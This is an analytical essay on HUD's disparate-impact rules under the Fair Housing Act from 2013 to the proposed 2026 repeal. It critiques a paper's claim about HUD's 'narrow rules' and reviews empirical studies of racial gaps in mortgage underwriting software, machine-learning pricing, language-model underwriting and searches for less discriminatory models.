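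A third objection came from a mortgage case. In *Bank of America Corp. v. City of Miami* (2017), Miami claimed that predatory loans had led to foreclosures that reduced its tax revenue. The Supreme Court required "some direct relation" between the lender's conduct and the harm. Commenters wanted HUD to add this requirement to the regulation. HUD declined because it applies to every claim for damages under the Act, including claims of intentional discrimination. A rejected applicant could usually meet the requirement anyway, because the lender's denial harms her directly.

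The Fifth Circuit's decision in *Lincoln Property* was harder to answer, because that court had held that the Supreme Court's test was stricter than HUD's. Supporters of the 2013 test counted more than 40 federal decisions since 2015 and said that only *Lincoln Property*, and trial courts bound by it, had found a conflict. HUD thought the Fifth Circuit had misread the Supreme Court, and argued that if the law was ambiguous, courts should defer to HUD's reasonable interpretation. The Supreme Court removed the basis for that second argument in June 2024, when it decided in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* that judges should no longer defer to agencies in this way. HUD therefore could not count on its regulation to change the law in the Fifth Circuit.

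Opponents also warned of quotas, as Justice Kennedy had. HUD replied that it knew of no case in ten years in which a court had applied the 2013 rule in a way that would impose a quota.

The Mortgage Bankers Association had stopped pressing for a new rule in 2020. Its newsletter, MBA NewsLink, covered the 2023 rule in *HUD Restores ‘Discriminatory Effects’ Rule*, which reported HUD's view that the 2013 test better matched how courts and the department had applied the Act for more than 50 years. By 2023, lenders had worked under that test for a decade.

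### Predictive models under the restored rule

The 2023 rule removed the prediction defense. In its 2021 proposal, HUD had argued the defense would in practice exempt most insurance practices, and many others that rely on predictions, "such as lending practices". Yet the 2020 rule had called a general exemption for insurers inappropriate. HUD also thought the defense would compare the wrong groups, but did not say which comparison would be right.

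HUD's replies to insurers take up about a third of the final rule and discuss prediction at length. Insurers wanted an exemption for risk-based practices, or at least a rule that a plaintiff loses once a company shows that its practice predicts losses. HUD refused, and its reasons also apply to lenders, because mortgage underwriting is based on risk too.

HUD's first reason was that an exemption would save companies little work. To qualify, a company would have to prove that its practice was based on risk, which takes the same evidence as the second step of the ordinary test. The main difference would be that the plaintiff could no longer propose a less discriminatory alternative.

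HUD also repeated its 2016 point that how well a factor predicts losses can vary with context and over time. A company can also use a predictive factor in a way that does not predict losses. For example, borrowers with high debt-to-income ratios may default more often, but that does not show that a lender needs to reject everyone above 43%.

HUD then described an insurer choosing between two practices that predict risk equally well, one of which has a larger discriminatory effect. A court could rule against this insurer without making actuarial calculations, because the insurer's own analysis would already show that the alternative was sound.

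Lenders that build models often have this kind of choice, as HUD does each year with its TOTAL scorecard. If a lender's files show that it rejected a model with the same accuracy and a smaller racial gap, the plaintiff has most of the evidence she needs for the third step.

HUD cited lending as evidence that the test was practical. It wrote that lenders, like insurers, base decisions on risk, and that they review their policies for unjustified effects without the "dire consequences" insurers predicted. HUD also cited *Dehoyos v. Allstate*, a 2003 decision in which the Fifth Circuit let customers pursue a claim that an insurer's credit-scoring system led to higher prices for non-white customers. The decision did not establish that the system was unlawful, but it shows that plaintiffs could bring disparate-impact cases against scoring formulas long before HUD had a rule.

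Some commenters asked HUD to protect lenders that collect demographic data to test themselves for discrimination. HUD answered that the Act already has a self-testing privilege, which prevents the department from obtaining the results of a covered test when it investigates a complaint. It refused to let lenders avoid liability by running tests. HUD's regulations limit the privilege to tests that produce information a lender could not get from its loan records, such as tests in which people pose as borrowers. The privilege probably does not cover a lender that runs two models on last year's applications and compares the results by race.

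### The claim about HUD's narrow rules

Kumar, Hines and Dickerson presented their paper in August 2022, between HUD's proposal and its final rule. They wanted to help computer scientists and financial regulators understand each other. After introducing the Fair Housing Act, they wrote that HUD "has specified narrow rules making disparate impact litigation difficult" and that, partly for this reason, mortgage algorithms were "not our main focus". They cited no source for the claim about HUD, and none of their 92 references is a HUD rule.

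Four HUD documents could be relevant:

| Document | Would it have made model cases harder? | Status in August 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 rule | No, it largely followed existing case law | In force |
| 2019 proposal | Yes, with three defenses for algorithms | Superseded by the 2020 rule |
| 2020 rule | Yes, with a prediction defense and stricter pleading | Blocked since October 2020 |
| 2021 proposal | No, it would restore the 2013 test | Awaiting a final rule |

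The claim therefore fits only documents that had no legal force. More than a year earlier, in its June 2021 proposal, HUD had stated that the 2013 rule "remains in effect" and that restoring it would affect regulated businesses only by confirming this.

Kumar and colleagues probably had the 2020 rule in mind, which would have been an easy mistake. According to HUD's *Discriminatory Effects Final Rule Fact Sheet*, the blocked text "shows up as the current regulation" and had been causing confusion about what plaintiffs had to prove. Someone who looked up section 100.500 in 2022 would have found the five-part pleading standard and the prediction defense, and wouldn't have realized that neither applied unless they knew about a court order in Massachusetts. The commentary could mislead people too. New America's *HUD’s New Rule Paves the Way for Rampant Algorithmic Discrimination* was a fair warning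 when the institute wrote it, but the rule it described never took effect.

Other parts of the paper also weaken the argument for setting mortgages aside. Kumar and colleagues note that the Supreme Court has recognized disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act but has made no similar ruling about ECOA. They report a general consensus that ECOA allows such claims, and say federal courts have consistently agreed since the 1980s. But by their account, disparate-impact claims had a firmer legal basis for mortgages than for car loans or credit cards.

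In the paper's version of the third step, the plaintiff argues that the lender "refused to use" a less discriminatory alternative. HUD had decided in 2013 that a plaintiff did not have to prove such a refusal, so the Fair Housing Act test was slightly easier for plaintiffs on this point than the one in the paper.

Even the 2020 rule would not have limited ECOA claims over mortgages, because HUD has no power to narrow ECOA. The rule would have been a reason to analyze mortgage models under ECOA alone, but not to leave them out of the analysis.

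### What was still difficult

Kumar and colleagues were right that disparate-impact cases against mortgage lenders were difficult. One reason was the Supreme Court's causation requirement, which the Fifth Circuit applied most strictly.

Proving a case was also expensive. Kumar and colleagues write that a plaintiff needs expert statistical testimony to show a disparity. HUD acknowledged that people who are refused a service or quoted a high price in a housing transaction typically "have no way of knowing the specific reasons".

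These problems are at least as serious for other loans. Kumar and colleagues note that evidence of discrimination is especially hard to find outside mortgages, because data on applicants' protected characteristics are generally unavailable.

The rule's future was also uncertain. From October 2020 to May 2023, the 2013 test remained in force only because of a preliminary order that a higher court could have reversed. Before that, HUD had spent more than two years trying to replace the test. One commenter told HUD that it made little sense to change procedures with each new administration. HUD replied, correctly, that the 2013 rule was the only disparate-impact regulation to have taken effect since Congress passed the Act in 1968. But a researcher planning a project lasting several years could still reasonably worry that the rule would change before the project ended.

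HUD's enforcement supported the claim more than its regulation did. In its fact sheet, HUD says that the previous administration "refused to pursue discriminatory effects cases" even before it issued the 2020 rule. This is one administration's account of its predecessor, and the fact sheet gives no case numbers. If that account is accurate, borrowers had a favorable regulation for several years but little help from the department responsible for enforcing it. The obstacle to disparate-impact claims over mortgages would have been HUD's choice of cases, which a new administration could change without writing a rule. A researcher who judged the law by HUD's actions before 2021 might well have concluded that such claims had little chance of succeeding.

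### Other reasons to study other loans

The word "partly" implies that Kumar and colleagues had other reasons, but they do not give them. Their paper suggests several.

ECOA covers every kind of consumer credit, so a paper about it can apply to more lenders than one about the Fair Housing Act. This may explain why the researchers chose ECOA, but not why they set mortgages aside. Their choice to discuss the CFPB, the Federal Trade Commission and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, may also have played a part. In 2021, the CFPB and three banking regulators asked the public about the use of artificial intelligence in finance, including whether lenders needed more guidance. HUD was not part of that request, so researchers hoping to influence the answer had reason to write about the laws those agencies enforced.

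New methods were also arriving in other kinds of lending. The paper's main example is Upstart, an online lender that used applicants' education in its model. In 2017, the CFPB sent Upstart a no-action letter, a formal statement that it did not plan to bring enforcement action, and Upstart agreed to report on how it approved loans and whether its model expanded access to credit. Several senators objected that using education data could lead to discrimination, and advocacy groups complained that the CFPB had not tried to replicate the company's own fair-lending analysis. Kumar and colleagues also cite a report that some financial technology companies had used social media profiles and how fast a person scrolled through the terms of service.

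Kumar and colleagues argue that regulators should look more closely at data meant to measure traits such as personality or intelligence, because those traits should not vary across groups. A lender would have more trouble justifying a racial gap that came from scrolling speed than one that came from missed payments. This was a sensible reason to concentrate on online personal loans in 2022. It is weaker now that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac also consider rent payments and bank transactions, although these are much more clearly connected to repaying a loan.

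One reason to study mortgages is their better demographic data, and Kumar and colleagues use such data. They cite research by Talia Gillis, a law professor, who trained a model to predict race from the variables in HMDA data. Together, the variables predicted race better than ZIP code did. Her result is evidence, from real mortgage data, of the problem in the earlier example of 25 weak inputs.

Kumar and colleagues also treat mortgages as the example to follow in their main policy proposal. They want regulators to encourage or require other lenders to collect data on race and sex, so that outsiders can check those lenders' decisions as they already can with mortgages. This may be another reason they wrote more about other loans, since those markets lack the data they were arguing for. They gave up little by setting mortgages aside because they did not analyze any loans, but an empirical researcher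 who did the same would give up much more.

### Federal action in 2024

Kumar and colleagues also wanted regulators to say which methods of making a model fairer were legal, such as using past applicants' race to correct biased training data. They cite Pauline Kim, a law professor who concluded that the law allows developers to remove bias from a process, but that courts would probably look closely at methods that resemble quotas. In 2022, they described the agencies' guidance on this question as "sorely lacking".

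In May 2024, HUD issued two guidance documents, one about companies that screen tenants for landlords and the other about online advertising. The first covered how the Fair Housing Act applies when a landlord or screening company relies on credit histories, eviction records or criminal records, including when software turns them into a score or recommendation. The second dealt with systems that decide who sees an advertisement for housing or credit. A lender could violate the Act, for example, if its advertising system kept mortgage offers away from Black users. People who never see an offer may never apply, and lenders' records of applications will not include them. Neither document explained how to test a mortgage underwriting model or how much accuracy a lender must give up for a smaller racial gap.

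The guidance also had less legal force than the 2023 rule. It explained HUD's interpretation of the Act but did not bind courts, and HUD can withdraw guidance without seeking public comment.

The Federal Housing Finance Agency came closer to addressing underwriting with a fair-lending rule for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, also published in May 2024. The rule put the agency's existing fair-lending oversight of the two companies into a regulation. It also required them to prepare three-year plans for reducing barriers that underserved groups face in the mortgage market, and to report on their progress.

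This approach had an advantage over lawsuits because the agency can examine Desktop Underwriter and Loan Product Advisor directly, and a change to either system affects lenders across the country. But the rule did not set a maximum racial gap or specify how the companies should search for less discriminatory models, and it gave applicants no new right to sue. The agency was also free to repeal the rule, and later did so.

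## What studies of automated mortgage decisions have found

HUD's rules matter for mortgage models only if the models produce unequal results. Researchers have looked for such results in interest rates, credit scores and approvals. They largely agree on the size of the raw gaps but disagree about which part counts as discrimination.

### Interest rates at online and traditional lenders

In *Consumer-lending discrimination in the FinTech Era*, Bartlett, Morse and colleagues (2022) studied mortgages that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac turned into securities or that the Federal Housing Administration insured. The lender bears little of the default risk on these loans, so it has little reason to charge equally risky borrowers different rates. Yet Black and Latino borrowers paid significantly higher rates than other borrowers of equivalent risk, especially in neighborhoods with many minority residents.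 Bartlett and colleagues estimated the extra cost at more than $450 million a year.

They also compared online lenders, which automate more of the process, with other lenders. On Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac loans, the racial gaps were about the same. On loans insured by the Federal Housing Administration, online lenders had smaller gaps for mortgages made from 2009 to 2015 and for refinances in 2018 and 2019. These results are less favorable to algorithms than the conclusion opponents of HUD's 2019 proposal had drawn from the same research. National Mortgage Professional's *Fintech Mortgage Proven To Reduce Racial Bias In Lending* describes a study from Case Western Reserve University and the American Enterprise Institute that found little or no gap at online lenders, after adjusting for loan size and the factors Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac use to price risk. The two studies conflict, so the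 word "proven" in that title is too strong.

Rates alone can also mislead, because a borrower can pay an upfront fee, called discount points, to get a lower rate. If one group buys fewer points, its rates will be higher even when lenders offer everyone the same terms. Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo (2024), in *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?*, looked at both rates and fees for 2018 and 2019. The unexplained gap in rates was 0.01 percentage points for Black borrowers and 0.02 for Hispanic borrowers, or $1 to $2 a month on a $200,000 loan. The unexplained gaps in upfront fees were $40 and $80, respectively. Lenders would tolerate gaps this small much more readily than a large gap in approvals, but the amounts add up over millions of loans.

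### Machine learning and imprecise scores

In a 2022 study, Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham, Ramadorai and Walther trained a simple model of default risk and machine-learning models on U.S. mortgage records, then simulated what would happen if lenders switched to machine learning. According to a summary by Bhutta and colleagues, the more sophisticated models could slightly reduce gaps in denials. But Black and Hispanic borrowers were less likely than white borrowers to gain from the change, and differences in interest rates grew.

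A flexible model might widen the gap in prices because it reconstructs race from other inputs, as in the earlier example of 25 weak inputs, or because it finds real patterns in default that a simpler model misses. Fuster and his co-authors attributed most of the effect to the second explanation. If they are right, a lender could improve its predictions and remove every proxy but still widen the gap. However, they simulated the market, and real lenders may set prices differently.

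Another problem is the credit data. Blattner and Nelson (2021), in *How Costly is Noise?*, found that credit scores are less precise for minority and low-income mortgage applicants. This is the situation in the earlier example of 100 applicants with short credit histories, where a model was right about the group on average but could not tell its safer members from its riskier ones. If the credit report contains too little information, a better formula would not help much, though better records might.

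Caro, Gillis and Nelson (2025), in *Differential Validity in Fair Lending*, argue that fair-lending practice overlooks disparities in how accurately lenders identify creditworthy applicants, because it concentrates on approval rates and interest rates. In a hypothetical example, two groups each have 100 applicants, of whom 70 would repay, and a lender approves 70 from each. In group A, 65 of the 70 approved applicants would repay. In group B, where the score is noisier, only 50 would. The approval rates are identical, so a plaintiff who compared them would find no disparity to present at the first step of a disparate-impact case. Yet the lender has turned away 20 creditworthy members of group B and only 5 of group A. It has also lent to 20 members of group B who will default, which harms them as well as the lender.

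### How much of the gap comes from the software

Most studies of denials use data that show only the lender's final decision. Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo, economists at the Federal Reserve, used the confidential version of the HMDA data, which since 2018 has also included the underwriting software's recommendation. They analyzed nearly 9 million applications from 2018 and 2019 for 30-year fixed-rate mortgages on the applicant's own home. Lenders had run all of them through Fannie Mae's Desktop Underwriter, Freddie Mac's Loan Product Advisor or the Federal Housing Administration's TOTAL.

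Lenders denied 18% of Black applicants and 8% of white applicants. The software did not recommend 14% of Black applicants and 5% of white applicants. The software's figures include files it sent to a human underwriter, so they are not quite the same as denial rates. Bhutta and colleagues estimate that the gap would still have been about 9 percentage points if every lender had followed the software. None of the three systems uses race or neighborhood as an input.

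The software recommended 86% of Black applicants and 95% of white applicants, a ratio of about 0.91, which is well above the 0.8 that the four-fifths rule requires. But it was nearly three times as likely not to recommend a Black applicant as a white one. The two comparisons suggest different conclusions, and HUD declined in 2020 to say which one decides whether a practice is discriminatory.

Bhutta and colleagues then used regression, a statistical method that estimates the gap between groups while holding other factors constant, or "controlling for" them.

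| Black–white gap, in percentage points | Lenders' denials | Software not recommending |
|---|---|---|
| No controls | 9.1 | 8.5 |
| Controlling for the software's recommendation | 4.3 | – |
| Also controlling for credit score, debt, loan size relative to home value, income, location and lender | 2.0 | 1.5 (same controls, without the recommendation) |

The average Black applicant had a credit score of 685, compared with 726 for the average white applicant, and had more debt relative to income and a smaller down payment. These differences account for most of the gap.

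The remaining 2 points could come from discrimination by lenders or from facts missing from the data, such as an applicant's cash reserves. Bhutta and colleagues make a good case that missing facts explain at least some of it. The software still had a gap of 1.5 points after the same controls, even though it isn't given applicants' race. They also compared the 100 largest lenders by strictness, meaning how often each rejected white applicants with a given financial profile. The unexplained gap between Black and white applicants was 0.7 points at the least strict third of lenders and 3.8 points at the strictest third. Strict lenders' borrowers also fell behind less often on government-backed loans. A strict rule applied to everyone would produce this pattern if Black applicants fell short of it more often. For comparison, a well-known study of Boston lenders in the early 1990s found an unexplained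 gap of about 8 points.

Lenders often attributed the unexplained denials to incomplete applications or trouble verifying information, and Black borrowers were far more likely than white borrowers to report delays that made them redo paperwork. The unexplained gap was also larger at online lenders, by 1.9 points for Black applicants. Bhutta and colleagues treat this as evidence against prejudice, since nobody at an online lender meets the applicant. But evidence against prejudice is no defense to a disparate-impact claim, and the larger gap is, if anything, a reason to examine the online lenders' own automated rules.

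Bhutta and colleagues measured disparate treatment and say their study does not cover disparate impact. Their conclusion that stronger fair-lending enforcement could do little to reduce gaps in denials therefore applies to enforcement against lenders who treat identical applicants differently, but not to cases that challenge the underwriting standards themselves. They acknowledge that lenders' overlays may not be fully justified when the government bears most of the credit risk. In the version published in the *Journal of Finance*, Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo (2025) again put the unexplained gaps at 1 to 2 points.

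### The Markup's analysis and the missing credit scores

In 2021 The Markup, a nonprofit news organization, published a much more alarming analysis of more than 2 million applications for conventional home-purchase loans, which have no government insurance. With 17 factors held constant, lenders were 80% more likely to reject Black applicants than similar white applicants, according to the version News 12 republished. The figures were 70% for Native American applicants, 50% for Asian and Pacific Islander applicants and 40% for Latino applicants.

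The industry had dismissed earlier analyses because they left out financial factors that were not yet public. The Markup could include some of those factors because the public HMDA data had expanded in 2018, but credit scores remained confidential. Peter and Pinto, of the AEI Housing Center, published a critique that relied on default rates, the approach the center had recommended to HUD in 2019.

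The missing credit scores are a serious weakness, because the average Black and white applicants' scores differed by 41 points in the Federal Reserve economists' data. News 12 says the applicants of color looked "almost exactly the same on paper" as the white ones, which nobody could know without their scores. If the white denial rate is 8%, an unexplained gap of 2 percentage points makes a Black applicant 25% more likely to be rejected, rather than 80%. The two studies cover different loans, so credit scores may not explain all of the difference between those figures.

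*Persistent Racial Disparities in U.S. Home Mortgage Lending* (2025) uses nearly a million applications from 2007 to 2016 and matches applicants on income, loan amount, location and a few other factors. It reports an approval rate 21.1 percentage points lower for Black applicants and calls this strong evidence of potential algorithmic bias. But HMDA data from those years include neither credit scores nor the software's recommendations, so they cannot show that an algorithm contributed to the gap.

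### What it means when controls shrink the gap

Lenders and their supporters say the drop from 9 points to 2 shows that applicants with similar finances mostly get similar decisions. Critics argue, like the plaintiff in the earlier example of two models, that the disparity comes through the control variables, so adjusting for them hides the effect of the lender's policy.

Statisticians call the two sides' complaints omitted-variable bias and included-variable bias. Omitted-variable bias arises when an analyst leaves out something that legitimately affects the decision, as The Markup had to. Included-variable bias arises when the analyst controls for something that should not have affected the decision. An extreme case would be controlling for arrest records in the earlier example of the lender that refused anyone who had one. That lender rejected 5% of group A and 20% of group B. Controlling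 for arrest records reduces this 15-point gap to zero, so the rule looks fair even though arrest records did not predict default.

*Mitigating Included- and Omitted-Variable Bias in Estimates of Disparate Impact* (Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues, 2018) proposes a way to reduce both biases. *Omitted and included variable bias in tests for disparate impact*, a summary of the approach, calls it risk-adjusted regression. The analyst first uses all the available information to estimate each applicant's risk, then compares the groups while controlling only for that risk. For the lender that asks about arrests, every applicant has the same 3% risk, so the 15-point gap remains. If people with arrest records defaulted more often, the gap would shrink by as much as the extra risk justified. The method depends on an accurate estimate of risk, but lenders observe repayment only from the applicants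 they approve.

Estimates of racial gaps in mortgage denials can vary greatly with the choice of controls. *Measuring Fairness in the U.S. Mortgage Market* (Elzayn, Freyaldenhoven and colleagues, 2025) estimated the Black–white gap with several sets of controls and several kinds of statistical model. Black applicants fared worse in every version, but the largest estimate was more than six times the smallest. The paper cites law professor Ian Ayres's rule for choosing controls, under which a test for disparate treatment should control for anything that plausibly influenced the lender, while a test for disparate impact should control only for factors with a plausible business justification.

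Ayres's rule is sensible for a researcher, but it doesn't fit the three steps of a disparate-impact case very well. Under HUD's 2013 test, the lender has to prove its justification at step two. A plaintiff who controls for credit scores and debt at step one because they are plausibly justified has conceded that justification before the lender has offered any evidence.

The critics' reading is right at the first step. The plaintiff has to show the effect of the policy she is challenging, so she should not control for the factors that policy uses. Of the figures in the table, she would start with the 9.1-point gap if she is challenging the whole underwriting process, or the 4.3-point gap if she is challenging only what lenders add to the software's recommendation. The 2-point figure belongs in a disparate-treatment case, where the question is whether a lender treated identical applicants differently.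 A lender in the Fifth Circuit could still argue that differences in credit history, which it did not create, caused the first two gaps.

Credit scores and debt become relevant at the second step, but this kind of regression cannot settle it. If the gap shrinks after controlling for scores, the lender used scores or something closely related to them, but did not necessarily need to. To show that need, the lender must present evidence about default, which will often be strong. The size of the remaining gap hardly matters at the third step, where the dispute is about alternatives.

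### Applicants who applied twice

Elzayn and colleagues matched HMDA records with loan-servicing data for about 39 million mortgages made from 2004 to 2021. Within two years, 8.3% of Black borrowers and 2.3% of white borrowers had fallen at least 90 days behind. Black borrowers also defaulted more often than white borrowers with the same credit score. A plaintiff would therefore struggle to argue that scores exaggerate Black applicants' risk on average. These results don't rebut Blattner and Nelson's criticism, which concerns the precision of scores rather than their average.

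Under the prediction defense in HUD's 2020 rule, default rates like these would have favored lenders. To study applicants near lenders' cut-offs instead, Elzayn and colleagues looked for people who had filed two nearly identical applications. HMDA data do not name applicants, so the researchers used an algorithm to group matching records. They estimate that more than 92% of the groups contain only one person's applications.

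Applicants with one approval and one denial were presumably close to the approval cutoff. Among them, Black borrowers defaulted more often than white borrowers, which suggests that lenders were, if anything, slightly more lenient toward Black applicants. But among people with several applications who eventually got a loan and repaid it, Black applicants were 6 percentage points less likely than white applicants to have had all their applications approved, so creditworthy Black applicants had a harder time getting approved than creditworthy white ones.

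Both results can be true. If a lender uses one cut-off for everyone and a larger share of Black applicants fall near it, more of those who would have repaid will be denied. Mathematicians have proved that a decision rule generally cannot satisfy several of these definitions of fairness at once when the groups' underlying risks differ. Disparate-impact law doesn't require a lender to satisfy all of them, but each side's expert can choose a respectable measure that helps the client.

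The sample is also limited because it leaves out anyone whose two applications differed much, and the second comparison leaves out everyone who never got a loan. Another limit is that the sample covers the pandemic, when the difference between Black and white default rates rose sharply.

### Language models given mortgage files

Bowen, Price and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Large Language Model Mortgage Underwriting*, tested general-purpose commercial language models, the technology behind chatbots, on real loan applications. They varied the applicant's stated race and credit score and asked the models for a decision and an interest rate. The models recommended more denials and higher rates for Black applicants than for white applicants with otherwise identical files (also reported in *AI exhibits racial bias in mortgage underwriting decisions, researchers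 find*, 2024). When the researchers told the models to make unbiased decisions, the gap in approvals disappeared and the gap in rates shrank.

Only the stated race differed between the files, so this experiment isolates the effect of stated race and tests for disparate treatment. Desktop Underwriter never receives an applicant's race, and a lender could withhold it from a language model too, although names and addresses might still reveal it. Telling a model to be unbiased would not necessarily reduce disparate impact, which can arise even when the model does not use race.

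Bowen and colleagues also found that the models' recommendations correlated strongly with real lenders' decisions, even though nobody had trained the models for underwriting. At step two, a lender would have to prove that its model predicts default, and agreement with other lenders' decisions is not evidence of that.

### Searching for a less discriminatory model

The third step depends on whether less discriminatory models exist. Black, Koepke and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* that they almost always do. Their argument starts from model multiplicity, the finding that many different models can predict an outcome equally well.

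Suppose two groups each have 100 applicants, of whom 60 would repay. One model wrongly rejects 5 creditworthy people in group A and 25 in group B, and it approves 5 people in each group who will default. A second model wrongly rejects 15 creditworthy people in each group and also approves 5 in each who will default. Both models approve 100 people, have 10 defaults and classify 80% of the 200 applicants correctly. But the first approves 60% of group A and 40% of group B, while the second approves 50% of each. A developer who looked only at accuracy would have no reason to prefer the second model and might never notice it.

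The example is a favorable one, because the two groups are equally risky and the models make many mistakes. Black and colleagues accept that a more accurate model leaves less room for improvement, since there are fewer errors to redistribute. Their real-world case is the online lender Upstart. Independent monitors found a model with a smaller disparity and comparable performance, without exploring every stage of development. The case supports the theory, but it did not involve a mortgage underwriting system.

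Evidence from mortgages is thinner. Researchers at the National Fair Housing Alliance trained underwriting and pricing models with a method that pushes the results for different groups closer together. *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Samad, Akinwumi and colleagues, 2025) reports that the method reduced racial disparities in approvals by 13% and borrowing costs for Black and Hispanic applicants by 20%, without making the models less accurate. If the 8.5-point gap in the software's recommendations also shrank by 13%, it would be about 7.4 points. That would be a worthwhile reduction, but most of the gap would remain. The Alliance campaigns for lenders to search for less discriminatory models, so an independent replication would be useful.

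Samad and colleagues (2025) compared five common types of model, from logistic regression to random forests, on public HMDA data from 2021. They suggest that a lender with few resources could start by comparing types of model before fine-tuning any one of them. HMDA data record what lenders decided, not whether borrowers repaid, so an "accurate" model in such a study is one that reproduces lenders' past decisions, including any unfair ones. A lender could reasonably argue in court that such accuracy is not evidence about credit risk.

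Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024), in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, studied how hard it is to find a model with a smaller disparity at a given level of performance. They proved that this is, in general, a problem for which nobody knows a fast method that always works. The difficulty seems manageable in practice. When they generated alternative models at random, some had smaller disparities on new data, occasionally with no loss of performance. A lender could honestly say that it had no way to find the best model, but not that the mathematics made a search pointless.

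*The Fair Lending Model* (2026), a study based on 35 interviews with people who work in and around fair lending, found that lenders have a minimum level of anti-discrimination practice that is largely missing in other fields. Beyond that minimum, lenders differ widely in how they test models and look for alternatives. They have done this work mainly because regulators examine them. Interviews cannot show how much the searches for alternatives reduced any gap, and lenders rarely publish the results.

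### Evidence about a single lender

A national average is poor evidence against any particular company because the unexplained gap varies by lender. Bhutta and colleagues estimated it separately for the 100 largest lenders. Some had no gap for Black applicants, but at least 85 had a gap above zero, and at least ten had one of 4 points or more.

Comparing a lender with its competitors can also mislead. Cornerstone Research's *When Mortgage Data Can't Prove Discriminatory Lending* (2025) compared the share of applicants at ten lenders whose debt payments took up at least half their income. The share was higher among Black than white applicants at all ten, but the difference varied by lender. A lender might therefore have a larger racial gap in denials than its competitors because of who applies to it. Cornerstone is a consulting firm whose economists testify in lawsuits, but its point is fair.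 A plaintiff would answer that the lender chose its debt limit, so the lender must also justify that limit's effect.

The number of applications also affects whether chance could explain a gap in denial rates. Suppose a lender receives 400 applications from Black borrowers and 3,000 from white borrowers, and denies them at the national rates of 18% and 8%. Chance would typically move the gap by about 2 points. The raw gap of 10 points is far too large to be luck, so a plaintiff can use it to show a disparity. But an unexplained gap of 2 points at the same lender could easily be luck. Except at the largest lenders, HMDA data are therefore better suited to the first step of a disparate-impact case than to proving disparate treatment.

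The confidential data can also help identify which practice to challenge. An investigator can count, by race, the applicants whom the software recommended but the lender rejected. If most of the racial gap in denials arises among these applicants, the likely cause is the lender's overlays (its own added requirements) or its handling of paperwork. If the gap appears in the software's recommendations, Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac is the better target for a challenge. A private plaintiff starts with only the public data, which omit the recommendations and credit scores.

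The parties cannot use these records to prove that the lender's model predicts default or that a better model exists. They need the model itself, its training data and the lender's repayment records. Even then, Laufer and colleagues point out, a court cannot just compare two models' scores on past data. A plaintiff's expert who has seen the records could build a model that memorizes them. That model could be perfectly accurate for the applicants the lender used to develop its own model and show no disparity among the later applicants in the records, yet be useless for new applicants.

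Developers avoid this problem by testing a model on data they did not use to build it. By the time a case reaches court, usually nobody has set any such data aside, so Laufer and colleagues think judges will have to ask whether an alternative is reasonable, for instance whether it is no more complicated than the lender's own model. A judge could also have the expert finalize the alternative and then test it on loans whose results come in later, although those would include only borrowers the lender's model had approved.

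## HUD withdraws from disparate-impact enforcement, 2025 to 2026

HUD can subpoena a lender's model, training data and repayment records, which private plaintiffs seldom see. In 2025 the department began withdrawing from disparate-impact cases, where those records matter most.

HUD's withdrawal began with Executive Order 14281, which President Donald Trump signed on April 23, 2025. The order made it federal policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible", although an executive order cannot amend a statute. It directed agencies to review their disparate-impact regulations and give low priority to enforcing them. It also gave HUD and other agencies 45 days to reconsider pending cases under the Fair Housing Act or ECOA that relied on the theory.

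Later that year, HUD issued a memo prioritizing cases of intentional discrimination, according to the National Apartment Association's *Federal Regulatory Changes Seek to Limit Disparate Impact Liability*, written for landlords. HUD also revoked guidance documents it considered inconsistent with the Act's text. Neither step required public comment.

Changing the regulation took longer. Around August 4, 2025, HUD sent a draft to the Office of Management and Budget, the White House office that reviews major rules. HUD disclosed this in a court filing that December and called the document a "draft final rule", as quoted in Consumer Finance Monitor's *HUD Proposes to Remove Its Fair Housing Act Disparate Impact Rule* (2026). That wording suggests HUD may have considered skipping the proposal stage, but it published a proposal on January 14, 2026.

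The proposal, three pages in the Federal Register, would delete section 100.500, which contains the 2013 test, and a sentence elsewhere in the regulations stating that a discriminatory effect can establish a violation. HUD tried to replace the test with a stricter one in 2020, but this proposal includes no replacement.

### HUD's reasons

HUD relied first on the executive order, quoting its claim that disparate impact creates a "near insurmountable presumption of discrimination" whenever groups have different outcomes. The claim describes the 2013 test poorly, because that test makes the plaintiff prove causation and lets the lender justify its practice. Credit scores differ widely by race, but Kumar and colleagues found no successful challenge to the scores. They would have found at least one if the presumption were nearly insurmountable.

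HUD's second reason was that case law keeps developing and its regulation no longer reflects current law. This is true in the Fifth Circuit, where courts apply a stricter test than HUD's. A lender there who read only section 100.500 would misjudge the law. But an outdated regulation can be updated, and HUD did not explain why lenders elsewhere would be better informed with no regulation.

HUD's third reason was *Loper Bright*, the 2024 Supreme Court decision that overruled *Chevron* deference. Since 1984, that doctrine had required judges to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. HUD concluded that its disparate-impact rules carried no special weight, and that courts rather than an agency should interpret disparate-impact liability.

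The first half of that conclusion is right, but the second half doesn't follow from it. *Loper Bright* left agencies free to keep publishing their interpretations, and HUD itself acknowledged that a court may still consider them. The decision weakens HUD's rule mainly in courts that already disagree with it. It also has little effect on the legal basis for disparate-impact claims in housing, because in 2015 the Supreme Court reached its own reading of the Fair Housing Act without resting its holding on HUD's rule.

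### Whether the repeal would change anyone's rights

HUD allowed 30 days for comments on the proposal, although its own policy is to allow at least 60. It justified the shorter period by writing that the proposal "does not change any requirements or affect any rights or obligations". Renee Williams criticizes the shorter period in *HUD Proposes to Eliminate Agency's Title VI Disparate Impact Regulations* (2026), written for the National Low Income Housing Coalition.

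Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *HUD Proposes to Rescind Fair Housing Act Disparate Impact Regulations* (2026) notes that HUD did not say disparate-impact claims are legally invalid. After a repeal, a rejected applicant could still file the same lawsuit in the same court under the Fair Housing Act. If the lender argued that the repeal had weakened the law, the applicant's lawyer could quote HUD in reply.

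That sentence is hard to reconcile with the rest of the proposal. HUD presented the repeal as part of an effort to reduce regulatory burdens and as a way to carry out an order meant to end disparate-impact liability, but if the regulation imposes no obligations, repealing it doesn't reduce any burden.

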